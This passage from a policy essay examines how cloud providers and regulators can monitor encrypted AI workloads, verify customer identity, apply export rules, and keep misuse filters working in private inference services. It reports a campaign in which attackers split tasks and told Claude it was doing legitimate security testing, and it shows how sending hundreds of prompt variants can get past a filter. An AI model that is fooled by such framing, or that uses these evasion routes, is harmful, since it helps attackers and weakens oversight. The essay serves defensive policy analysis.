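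Nertney and Mandakolathur write that confidential mode limits this route to information about the card's health, but they don't list what that information includes. Power and temperature readings seem likely to remain available, because operators need them to prevent overheating and overloaded circuits. A cloud company could check this in an afternoon by testing one of its own servers.

| Reading | Can the provider get it in confidential mode without trusting the tenant? |
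|---|---|
| Power draw | Yes, from a meter or probe outside the GPU, and probably from the maintenance computer |
| Temperature | Probably, from the maintenance computer |
| Data moving between CPU and GPU | Perhaps a rough estimate, since the encrypted data pass through memory the operator can read |
| How busy the GPU and its memory are, and how much memory is in use | No known route |
| Clock speeds | No known route |

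(Some of the register fields that Gu and colleagues could still read on an H100 might fill a few of these gaps.)

The provider would therefore have to rely mainly on power readings. Gargiulo and Kulp got 97% from the current alone, but even their slowest test used about 38,000 measurements a second. Rahman and Tajdari took only one reading a second but used nine kinds of reading. Neither study tested slow readings of power alone, which a cloud company could get most cheaply. But Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's Azure cloud in which inference drew less power than training, so even slow readings would probably help somewhat in telling the two apart.

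A power-based classifier may well work on confidential jobs, since well-configured ones draw almost the same power as open ones. Confidential mode makes each training step take longer, so a classifier trained only on open jobs might do worse. But a provider could run its own confidential training jobs and add them to the classifier's training data.

Measuring the right chip's power use could be harder. NVIDIA has supported several confidential virtual machines on one server since August 2025, each with its own GPU, so a meter on the whole server would combine the power use of several customers' jobs. Gargiulo and Kulp's H200 was a plug-in card with its own power cable, but the GPU modules in most large training servers draw power through a shared circuit board, so a provider would need another way to attach a probe.

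Rahman and Tajdari found the exchange of results between chips a valuable clue, but confidential mode hides part of it. When a tenant rents eight Hopper GPUs in this mode, NVIDIA also gives the tenant's virtual machine control of the four switches that connect them. The provider then has no obvious way to measure traffic inside the server, even though the links are unencrypted. It can still measure traffic between servers, which a large run needs but a job on eight GPUs does not.

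### When training consists mostly of inference

Both studies treat training and inference as different kinds of work, but reinforcement learning uses both. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer updates the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is ordinary inference and can take up much of the computing.

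Neither study's list of workloads includes reinforcement learning, so its effect on their classifiers' accuracy is unknown. If the same chips alternate between producing attempts and updating weights, a classifier would presumably recognise the updates but would label much of the rest as inference. A five-second recording could easily miss the updates.

A developer might also use separate chips for the two tasks. Suppose 800 chips produce attempts and 200 update the weights. A perfect classifier would label 800 chips as doing inference and 200 as doing training, but a regulator who counted only the 200 would miss four-fifths of the computing that went into the model.

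This matters most for rules that treat training and inference differently. Rahman and Tajdari cite a proposed international agreement that would restrict training above certain thresholds while allowing inference. Whoever enforced it would have to determine whether the 800 chips were doing inference or taking part in a restricted training run, and couldn't tell from their power draw. Limiting a customer's total computing would avoid the question, but it would also restrict companies that only serve a popular model to many users.

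The traffic between the two groups of chips may be easier to detect than the work they do. The chips producing attempts need fresh copies of the weights as the model improves. A full copy of a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, is 140 gigabytes. A service that only answers users' questions has little reason to load a new model every few minutes or hours. If the two groups are in different servers, the provider could see these transfers on its network even when it can't read them. But developers could probably make the transfers smaller by compressing them, as they have done in training over the internet.

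## Anonymous customers and identity checks

Even accurate outside measurements of a job don't identify the person behind it. Premise 3 of the argument is that anonymity breaks the link between a workload and a responsible person. How far that is true depends on who needs to make the link and how large the workload is.

A customer is anonymous to an observer who can't tell which member of some group is behind a job. Hiding among three possible customers is much harder than hiding among 10,000. Anonymity also depends on the observer, since a customer may be anonymous to a cloud company but not to the bank that handled the payment.

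A false name used consistently protects a customer less than full anonymity. If the customer rents chips from three providers under the same false name, a regulator can still add up the rentals. Seferis and Fist's method for detecting divided training runs requires only a code that stays the same for each customer. The regulator needs the true name only if it wants to act on what it finds.

### Four roles behind one account

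"The customer" can mean up to four different people or companies. Here is an imaginary case in which they are all different:

| Role | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | Whoever signed the contract | A reseller in Singapore |
| Payer | Whoever supplies the money | A trading company in Dubai |
| End user | Whoever decides what the chips run | A laboratory in a third country |
| Beneficial owner | The individual who ultimately owns or controls a company | An investor with 60% of the laboratory |

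The provider could fully verify the reseller's registration and bank details and still know nothing about the laboratory. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* cites the American definition of a beneficial owner, which covers anyone who has substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it. If five partners owned 20% each, none would meet the ownership threshold, so the provider would have to work out which of them had substantial control.

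A provider that knew all four still couldn't read a confidential job, and reading every line of a job might not reveal who was behind it. But confidential mode does help customers stay anonymous. Code and data often contain usernames, email addresses and comments that could identify a customer, and confidential mode hides them from the provider.

### How customers hide their names

Lu lists several ways to get around an identity check: lying, using stolen passwords or identity documents, hiding behind a shell company, and buying access to an account a provider has already verified. A shell company has no real business of its own and exists to hold assets or sign contracts for someone else. Egan and Heim hoped that a new American requirement for companies to report their beneficial owners, due to start in January 2024, would make shell companies less useful, but in March 2025 the Treasury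 exempted companies formed in the United States.

Resellers can hide customers without anyone intending to deceive. A reseller rents chips in bulk and rents them out again in smaller amounts, so the provider sees one large customer where there may be hundreds of small ones. The provider's estimate of the total computing is correct, but it doesn't show how much each of the reseller's customers uses. A single developer could be using most of the chips, or none of the customers might be training a model.

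Paying in cryptocurrency avoids the bank and its identity check, but it doesn't always hide the payer. Bitcoin payments appear in a public ledger under strings of characters instead of names, and anyone who connects a string to a person can see that person's payments. The connection often comes from an exchange, a company that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money and in many countries has to check its customers' identities. Monero and a few other currencies hide the sender and the amount.

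The size of the bill limits how much this helps. At the prices used earlier, a training run of 10^24 operations costs about $4 million, and one of 10^26 costs about $430 million. A customer might manage to pay the smaller bill in cryptocurrency without attracting much attention, but the larger payment would stand out. Egan and Heim point out that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually involve negotiations with a sales team, which may already investigate the customer to check that it can pay.

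### Renting from strangers

On some marketplaces, GPU owners can be as anonymous as the customers. The marketplace matches people who have spare chips with people who want to rent them, and may have only an email or payment address for each. On Akash, for example, GPU owners bid for jobs and customers can pay from a cryptocurrency wallet.

The approach of Heim and colleagues relies on providers to give the regulator information, but a regulator can't request billing records from an owner it can't identify. It could ask the marketplace instead if a company runs it, but some marketplaces are mostly software on a public ledger.

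Renting from a stranger is also risky for the customer, whose data is on a machine in an unknown place. Confidential computing reduces that risk, so it could make these marketplaces more attractive to people with valuable data or models.

The number of chips a marketplace advertises can overstate how much computing one customer could get from it, because owners can list the same chip in several places or list chips that are busy. Training runs over the internet show how many chips independent owners have managed to combine. One such run, Covenant-72B, used about 160 B200s, equivalent to around 360 H100s.

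The commercial market is far larger. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that about 9 million H100 equivalents are available to rent, 25,000 times as much as Covenant-72B used. Google's TPUs alone come to almost 4 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

But rental marketplaces may well offer far more chips than Covenant-72B used. Suppose one had 10,000 H100s, about 0.1% of King's total, and a single customer rented them all for 90 days. If the chips worked as efficiently as they would in one data centre, they could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. In practice they would perform fewer, because they would be in different buildings with slow connections between them.

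A run of 10^26 operations therefore looks out of reach on such a marketplace. But a run of 10^24 needs only about 600 H100s for 90 days, so a strict limit at that level would have to cover marketplaces as well as the big cloud companies.

### Paying without being recognised

Even if the account has a false name, the customer's internet address may reveal who is using it. The customer can hide that address from the provider by sending messages through a relay, which is a server run by another company. The customer encrypts each message so that only the provider can read it. The relay company then learns the customer's address but not what the messages say, and the provider sees only the relay's address. If the two companies compare their records, they can link the messages to the customer's address.

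The provider also wants proof that somebody has paid. In the early 1980s, the cryptographer David Chaum invented the blind signature, which lets a company sign a token without seeing it, so the company cannot recognise the token later.

A toy version with small numbers shows how this works. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. The seller signs a number by raising it to the seventh power, and the seven is the seller's secret. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it, because cubing undoes the seventh power. Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples wants to buy an hour on one GPU:

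1. The hospital picks a random token number, 5, and another random number, 2, to disguise it.
2. It cubes the 2, which gives 8, and multiplies 5 by 8. The result is 40, which becomes 7.
3. It pays the seller, shows its registration papers and sends the 7. The seller never sees the 5.
4. The seller checks the papers and raises 7 to the seventh power. The result is 823,543, which becomes 28. The seller sends this back.
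5. The hospital divides 28 by 2 and gets 14, which is the seller's signature on the number 5.
6. Weeks later, the hospital sends the 5 and the 14 to the provider through a relay.
7. The provider cubes 14 and gets 2,744, which becomes 5, so the signature is genuine. It checks that nobody has used token 5 before, marks it as used and gives the hospital its hour.

The seller's records contain the hospital's name and the number 7. The provider's records contain 5 and 14. Even if the seller and the provider are the same company, it can't match these records, because other tokens could also have produced 7. For example, a customer who disguised token 32 with the number 5 would also have sent 7. Real systems use numbers with more than 600 digits, so nobody can guess the secret power.

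Tokens like these protect small customers well but large ones badly. By Heim and colleagues' figures, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 130 million H100-hours. If each token pays for one hour, someone has to buy about 130 million tokens, and the seller sees that customer's identity documents. Very few customers could have bought so many, so the developer would be one of only a few candidates.

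A seller could also limit the number of tokens each customer may buy. The provider would then know that every buyer had passed an identity check, and that nobody could run a large job without collecting tokens from many people. It still wouldn't know who was behind any particular small job. Blind-signed tokens are often thought of as a way to avoid identity checks, but here they would let a provider check its customers without keeping a record of what each of them did. (They are a more natural fit for chat services, where each user needs very little computing.)

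### Whom to check, and how closely

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where the law requires banks to identify their customers and report suspicious activity. In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed similar checks for customers who use enough compute to train a frontier model. They suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. Training GPT-4 cost $50 million by one estimate, so the checks would have applied to only a handful of customers.

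The provider would keep a running total of each customer's use, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. The checks would go well beyond the name, address and payment card that providers normally collect:

- **The company:** proof of registration, its legal form, and its directors and board members.
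- **Its owners and key staff:** names, dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers, which the provider would compare with official registers.
- **The project:** a general description of what the compute is for, and details of anyone to whom the customer rents it out.
- **Changes during the contract:** a sudden increase in computing, or use that looks different from the stated purpose.

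Providers would report to the government any customer that matched a high-risk profile. Possible warning signs include unclear funding, close links to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than today's leading models need. Egan and Heim also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would let two providers find their shared customers without showing each other the rest of their lists.

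Most of this works equally well on confidential jobs, because the information comes from documents and billing records. The exception is the project's purpose. Egan and Heim acknowledged that providers would struggle to verify what a customer said about it, and suggested looking at the type of cluster the customer ordered and how its chips were connected.

The experience of banks is a reason not to expect too much from identity checks. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, until the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. In 2022, financial companies in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime, yet shell companies remained a problem. Egan and Heim expected know-your-customer (KYC) checks to cost far less for compute because so few customers would be involved. For the same reason, they thought a government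 team could investigate some of the companies itself.

That seems right for the largest runs. A false identity that passes a check of a form and a copied passport may be exposed by a visit to the office of a company that has just ordered 32,000 chips.

### The American draft of 2024

The Commerce Department's draft rule of January 2024 would have required cloud providers to check foreign customers' identities. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, it covered American companies and their foreign resellers. When a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had to report the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses.

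Providers only had to report training runs they had "knowledge" of, but the department defined that word broadly. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, knowledge included awareness of a high probability of such a run, and the department could infer that awareness from wilful blindness. A provider therefore couldn't safely avoid reporting by ignoring obvious signs.

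In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the i2Coalition, a trade group, argued that providers should be able to rely on a customer's own declaration about its AI models. A declaration from someone determined to hide is weak evidence. But if the job runs in confidential mode, the provider may have little other evidence, and a false declaration could at least give prosecutors grounds to charge the customer.

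The draft was still a proposal in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. By then, President Trump had revoked the order that the reports on training were based on. The identity checks were based on a separate order, which Trump had signed in January 2021, at the end of his first term. Later American efforts have mostly used export controls.

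### Renting chips that a company may not buy

NVIDIA may not sell its Blackwell chips to Chinese customers, but for years Chinese companies could generally rent them over the internet. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that American law controls the export of items, and a chip in a Malaysian data centre doesn't move when someone in China uses it. According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, has held since 2009 that cloud services are not exports.

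The research firm SemiAnalysis has reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is Oracle's largest customer. ByteDance and Oracle's largest shared cluster is in Southeast Asia and could grow to the equivalent of about 250,000 Blackwell B300 chips.

Oracle and outside analysts know that ByteDance is the customer. The rental didn't depend on a shell company or encryption, because the law mostly allowed it.

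King estimated in May 2026 that Chinese companies were renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. The upper figure counts everything available to rent, and King thinks the true number is probably near the bottom of the range. Even 670,000 would increase the AI compute available to China by about 60%. Based on Heim and colleagues' figures, that many would be enough for eleven training runs of 10^26 operations at once.

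The top of King's range is 13 times the bottom, although cloud companies could presumably find out how much they rent to Chinese customers by searching their own records. King isn't aware of any provider that shares this figure with the US government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* concludes that the government needs KYC or something like it to know how China is using rented chips. So far the main obstacle has been that nobody was required to collect the information, which is a much easier problem to fix than encryption.

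### From rented chips to parent companies

BIS started to narrow this gap in May 2025. In a policy statement, BIS (2025) warned that companies might need a licence to supply or use advanced chips to train Chinese customers' models if they knew the models were for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

That kind of rule is vulnerable to encryption, because a provider that can't read a job is unlikely to know what the model is for. The statement adds that exporters may not "self-blind" to avoid needing a licence, but it doesn't mention confidential computing. Offering confidential mode to every customer as a security feature would probably not count as self-blinding, but it might if the provider offered it to a customer it already suspected.

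Congress has considered two bills on remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over it. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, as eeNews Europe reported, but the Senate had not voted on its version by the end of July. IAPS notes that the Senate version covers customers who rent machines directly but not those who train a model on a managed platform, where the provider runs more of the software. The Cloud Security Act of June 2026 would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

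In November 2026, without waiting for Congress, BIS (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from getting round export controls by renting chips in third countries. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for companies with American parents.

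| American measure | What a provider has to find out | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Draft rule, January 2024 | Who its foreign customers are, and whether their models could help with cyberattacks | Not enacted as of March 2025 |
| Policy statement, May 2025 | Whether a Chinese customer's model has a military-intelligence or weapons use | Issued |
| Remote Access Security Act | Depends on the rules BIS would write | Passed by the House; awaiting a Senate vote in July 2026 |
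| Cloud Security Act, June 2026 | Nothing, since reporting would be voluntary | Introduced |
| Export rule, November 2026 | Where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and how much compute the customer gets | In force |

The November rule, the newest American rule on rented chips, depends on the customer's identity and the size of the job, not on what the customer runs. A provider can determine identity and size even when the job is entirely encrypted. Premise 2, the claim that encryption removes too much of what providers can observe, is therefore a weak objection to this rule.

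Premise 3 matters more because a Chinese company that wants to keep renting now has a reason to hide its ownership, which it mostly didn't have before. It could rent through a company in another country whose owners on paper have no connection to China. For the rule to work, providers will have to find out who really owns the account holder, and their success with customers who rented openly isn't evidence that they can do this.

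### Rules in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act requires a company that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations to notify the European Commission. This rule works for developers who want to sell their models openly in Europe, but a developer who is hiding won't send the notification. The Act doesn't require cloud companies to check who is training models on their chips, or to notify the Commission when a developer doesn't.

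China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to verify users' real identities for many online services, and Chinese cloud companies ask their customers for identity documents. Those checks don't depend on how much compute a customer uses. Lu notes that Chinese policy discussions suggest the country may also be considering rules based on compute.

### The civil-liberties objection

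Lu's argument that opening encrypted jobs may be an unlawful search depends partly on who does the searching. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. But courts may treat a company as the government's agent if it searches mainly because the law requires it to.

Lu compares this with the rules on images of child sexual abuse. American law requires online platforms to report such images when they find them but doesn't require them to look, and several courts have therefore treated the platforms' own searches as private. A duty to report training runs that a provider already knows about would be similar, but requiring the provider to examine what customers are training would be much closer to a government search.

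A customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu argues that encrypting data can create one, as locking a briefcase does. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has not historically protected. Lu replies that the Supreme Court has since become more protective of digital data, for example by requiring police to get a warrant before searching a phone.

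The First Amendment raises a different problem. The government can usually require a business to disclose undisputed facts, such as a customer's name, if doing so isn't too burdensome. Whether a model could help hackers is a judgement, so courts might be less willing to make a provider report it. An order to build a way into encrypted jobs would face even stricter scrutiny. Lu expects such an order to fail because it would expose every customer's data to find a few dangerous models, and the developers of those models could add their own encryption.

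Lu recommends limiting what information the government can request and which companies have to provide it. Chips might eventually report how much computing they have done, and where, without revealing the data. Lu accepts that regulators would learn less this way, which might make monitoring less useful.

This is a strong argument against reading customers' jobs, but it does very little to protect their anonymity. Lu thinks the Fourth Amendment probably doesn't cover names, payment details and usage records. In 1979, the Supreme Court decided that it doesn't protect the numbers people dial, because callers have already given them to the phone company. The same reasoning would apply to a cloud customer, which has already given its name and payment details to the provider.

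Identity checks can also harm legitimate customers. A journalist or dissident may need to rent a machine without giving a name, and stored passport copies are a target for thieves. Some of Egan and Heim's warning signs could also cast suspicion on innocent customers, such as a company with a director who has a post at a Chinese university.

The usual reply to the privacy objection is that checks can be limited to very large users. No private individual spends $50 million on computing, and a company that does has already given similar information to its bank. This answers most of the objection, but only if lawmakers limit the checks. The 2024 draft required them for foreign customers generally, and a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking everybody. Egan and Heim themselves suggested that providers could run light checks on all customers as well as full checks on the largest.

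A lower threshold would also cover many more people. A training run at the revoked American limit for biological models needs only about 60 H100s for 90 days and costs less than a million dollars, which a university laboratory could afford. If customers ran such jobs in confidential mode, the provider would have to check everyone who rented that much computing power, whatever kind of data they used.

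## AI services that cannot read their users' prompts

Most people who use AI don't rent chips but send prompts to a company that runs a model for millions of users, so a cloud company's identity checks don't cover them. Some of these AI companies now offer private inference, a service whose provider can't read users' prompts or the model's answers. This barely affects chip counting, because a chatbot needs much the same hardware whether or not the provider can read the conversations. But it makes misuse harder to catch, because AI companies detect misuse partly by looking at what users type.

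### Who can read the prompts

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) names three parties to an AI service: the model's owner, the user, and the company that supplies the machines. A design can protect the user's data, the model's weights, or both. Services that advertise confidential computing can therefore differ a lot in which parties they prevent from reading the data or the weights.

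| Arrangement | Who can read the prompts? | Who could notice misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer runs its model on rented machines and shuts out only the cloud company | The user and the developer | The developer, as on an ordinary service |
| A developer runs its model in a TEE that shuts out the developer too | Only the user | Software inside the TEE, and the developer if that software sends an alert |
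| A user runs an openly available model in a rented TEE | Only the user | Nobody who relies on the content, though the cloud company knows who pays and for how many chips |

In Gloria Z's example, someone runs an AI assistant in a protected machine at Amazon, and the assistant sends its prompts to Anthropic's Claude. Amazon can't read the assistant's data, but Anthropic receives every prompt. Large labs could hide all their work from the cloud companies in this way and still police their own users as well as before, unless they also made themselves unable to read users' prompts.

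### How WhatsApp summarises messages it cannot read

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. If it sent them to an ordinary AI server for a summary, its parent company Meta could read them there. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last updated in October 2026, describes a service meant to prevent this. It runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100s in Meta's own infrastructure, so the TEE has to keep out the company that built it. A request goes through these steps:

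1. The phone gets an anonymous token from Meta, good for a limited number of uses. The token shows that a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user, but not which one.
2. The phone asks for a connection through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which removes the phone's internet address.
3. Meta's gateway checks the token and picks a machine without knowing whose phone it is. A corrupt employee therefore can't steer one person's messages to a machine that the employee has tampered with.
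4. The machine sends its attestation. The phone checks AMD's signature, and checks that the report contains a random number the phone has just supplied, so that nobody can reuse an old report. It also checks that the software's hashes appear in a log kept by Cloudflare, a third company. If a check fails, the phone sends no messages.
5. The phone and the TEE agree on a key, and the phone sends the messages. A program in the TEE passes them to one or more models in other TEEs, after the same kind of check.
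6. The summary goes back to the phone in encrypted form. The TEE has no database and saves nothing from the request. In a longer conversation, the phone has to send the whole history again with every new question.

Some information still reaches Meta. If the model needs to search the web, it writes a query of up to 100 characters and sends it unencrypted to Meta, which passes it to a search engine without the user's name. Users can turn this off. For some features, the phone connects directly to a machine that Meta's system has picked, and Meta may then see the phone's internet address, though not the messages.

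The software in the TEE also sends Meta a few readings, including GPU utilization, memory use, temperature and power draw. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used all of these, and a cloud company would struggle to get some of them from a confidential job without trusting the tenant. Here the attestation covers the reporting software, so the readings would be harder to fake. A private service can therefore hide every conversation and still disclose a fair amount about how much computing it does.

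### What Apple, Google, Tinfoil and Anthropic do differently

Apple started Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* promises, much as Meta does, that the service uses personal data only to answer the request, keeps none of it, and hides it even from Apple's staff. At first the service ran only on Apple's own chips.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, with NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple doesn't control those buildings, so it keeps a permanent ledger of every machine in the service. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation for components an attacker could use to steal user data depends on chips from at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's mistake shouldn't be enough to expose users. Apple promised to publish all the programs for inspection,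 and Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, write that the two companies built an open-source version of the software that hosts the service. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

Google's service, Private AI Compute, launched in late 2025 and runs on the company's TPUs. *OpenPcc* (2026) calls its privacy claims difficult to verify, because Google has released neither the source code nor the compiled programs.

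The start-up Tinfoil offers openly available models inside TEEs. The companies that trained those models don't help run the service, so any policing is up to Tinfoil or its customers. Gloria Z lists it with the services from Apple, WhatsApp and Google as a design already in production.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* is a research design, and Anthropic hasn't launched a service based on it. In the design, a small protected program called the loader decrypts prompts and model weights and passes them to the AI chips. A key server releases the decryption keys only after an attestation shows that the loader is running approved code. But another Anthropic server must first decrypt each prompt to prepare it for the model, and the paper doesn't describe how that server is secured. Anthropic also relies on its cloud providers to protect the building and the hypervisor.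 As published, the design is better at preventing theft of Claude than at preventing Anthropic from reading conversations.

In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company was "very serious" about encrypting ChatGPT conversations, probably starting with temporary chats, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025). OpenAI later put client-side encryption on its long-term roadmap and said it should make private conversations inaccessible even to the company. As of early December 2026, OpenAI doesn't seem to have released this encryption.

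### What the auditors found at WhatsApp

Meta hired two security firms to examine Private Processing. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from a 12-week review, eight of them high-severity. NCC Group (2025) examined the message summaries and reported 21 problems, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta fixed the flaws that broke its privacy promise. One serious problem was that the phone couldn't tell a fresh attestation from an old one, so the phone now supplies a random number each time. The auditors also found that Meta could have used changes of encryption keys to work out which user was behind a request. Fastly now distributes the keys so that Meta can't give one user a special set.

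These were mistakes in the software around the chip, so Meta could patch them. They suggest that even a large company with a strong commercial reason to make its system secure needs outside help. Another complaint was that nobody outside Meta could rebuild its programs from the source code and confirm that the result matched Meta's version. Meta gives eligible researchers the finished programs, but those are much harder to read than source code, and a small backdoor could be easy to miss.

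Trail of Bits concluded that any input the attestation doesn't measure can become a vulnerability. The same goes for safety filters. If a filter reads its list of forbidden topics from an unmeasured file, the operator could empty the file without changing the attestation.

### How AI companies catch misuse

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. They split the work into small tasks that looked innocent individually, and told Claude that it was doing security testing for a legitimate firm. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in September, spent ten days working out how far it went, and banned the accounts as it found them. Detecting and investigating the campaign would have been very difficult if Anthropic had been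 unable to read the conversations and had deleted each one after answering.

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of business customers' prompts and responses for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Some customers have zero data retention, which means the company deletes the content once it has answered. This is weaker protection than private inference, because the company's servers can still read a prompt while they process it. But it still removes the logs, so the labs' response to it in 2026 is a good indication of how much they need the logs.

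Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, even for businesses that previously had none, and it accepted that this would annoy customers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. In one method, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Automated systems can also recognise espionage and extortion campaigns more easily when they can look at many requests together.

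Anthropic later made an exception, described in its *Covered Models*, that lets eligible customers temporarily use some of these models without retention for their own internal business. Filters still check all traffic as it arrives. So the company seems to consider live filters good enough for a while, at least for businesses it has vetted.

Companies also look at who pays for an account, when its requests arrive, how many there are, and which accounts share a payment card. Private inference can leave all of this visible. A developer could process prompts in a TEE, where it can't read them, and still require every user to log in under a real name. WhatsApp's service also hides most account patterns, but it does this with its relay and anonymous tokens, not its TEE.

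### Moving the filters inside the TEE

A filter is a program, often a smaller AI model, that can run in the TEE next to the main model, so no employee needs to read anything. Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that confidential computing can support strong safeguards without making human access routine.

Anthropic has suggested that its loader might one day run only prompts that a safety classifier had signed. This would be hard to bypass, because removing the classifier would change the software's hash, and the key server would then withhold the keys needed to decrypt the model's weights. Rate limits can also work, as with WhatsApp's tokens, which let Meta limit how often people use the service without knowing who they are.

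Meta already seems to have filters of this kind. The components it records in Cloudflare's log include an "integrity database" and thresholds for "integrity checks", and "integrity" is Meta's usual word for content moderation. Meta deliberately hides the filters' results from itself. It also hides how much traffic goes to any classifier, because that might reveal the results. A filter like this could therefore block a request without Meta learning that someone had made it.

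A developer could instead let the service send it an alert about a conversation. Even an alert with no text attached reveals something about the conversation, and one labeled "biological weapons, severe" reveals a lot. If the service is also anonymous, the developer learns that someone asked about biological weapons but has no account to ban.

Attestation can show which filter ran, but not whether it works well. Meta publishes the hashes of its models and system prompts but keeps the contents private, so an outsider could confirm that a filter model hadn't changed but couldn't test what it blocks. Publishing the filter would make that testing possible, but it would also help attackers look for gaps, as a stolen copy of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would.

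### Harm spread over many conversations

Suppose a filter blocks 99% of requests for cyberattack instructions, and an attacker sends 300 versions of the same request. If each version has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. This is only a rough guide, because real variations aren't independent. A company with logs would see one account fail hundreds of times in a row. WhatsApp's software treats every request as unrelated to the last, so it would not detect the repeated attempts.

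A rate limit helps here. If the attacker could send only 20 requests a day, the chance of success on any one day would be about 18%, and all 300 attempts would take 15 days. But a rate limit does nothing to stop a campaign like the one from 2025, where each task looked innocent and gave a filter little basis for blocking it.

In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a possible answer for business customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across related requests while the content stays in customer-controlled storage, or in OpenAI's storage encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff see only an alert's category and severity. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

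Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, due to roll out in phases from the autumn of 2026. It also keeps the logs in the customer's cloud account and checks them automatically, but it sends the alerts to the customer. The customer then has to find people to deal with the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

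Alerting only the customer makes sense for a bank worried about stolen passwords or a rogue employee, because the bank wants to know. It works much less well if the customer is a front company for the attackers, because the alert would tell them they had been noticed. OpenAI's version is stronger in this case because OpenAI also gets a signal and can act on it. Either system would have trouble with a group that spreads its work over several customers' accounts, unless it can compare logs that different customers hold under different keys.

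In serious cases, OpenAI's rules allow it to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for some models, after written notice, and have people review the content its classifiers flag. It also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, whatever the customer's settings, because the law requires it to report them. A provider that can't read its users' data lacks these options unless it builds them into its service.

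In principle, the same approach could work for private inference, with the TEE keeping an encrypted log that only an approved filter could open. But Apple and Meta both promise that their services keep nothing, so they would have to give up one of their main selling points. WhatsApp's software would also need to tell which requests came from the same person, and its tokens are designed to prevent that.

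### Misuse that nobody has written a filter for

A company that keeps logs can respond to the discovery of a new kind of attack by searching the past 30 days for other people who have done the same thing, while a service that deletes everything can only look for later cases.

Meta can at least start looking for new kinds of misuse quickly. Every three hours, it updates the list of software that phones should reject, and each signed list expires after a day. It could probably force out an old filter within about a day of releasing a new one. A filter built on a language model might also catch some new kinds of misuse without an update, if it is told to look for serious harm in general rather than particular topics.

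Finding out about the new attack is harder. A company that can't read conversations has to learn about it from victims, the police, outside researchers or its own tests. WhatsApp lets users export a report of their messages, the responses and the software that handled them, which could help an honest user prove that a filter had failed. But reports are off by default, and an attacker has no reason to turn them on. Tetali's talk lists incidents, appeals and software updates among the challenges of these designs.

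Quick updates also put users at risk, because a government could pressure a company to add a filter that reports political speech. Outsiders could see from Cloudflare's log that something had changed, but if the filter was one of the models Meta keeps private, they couldn't see what it detected.

### An open model with no filters

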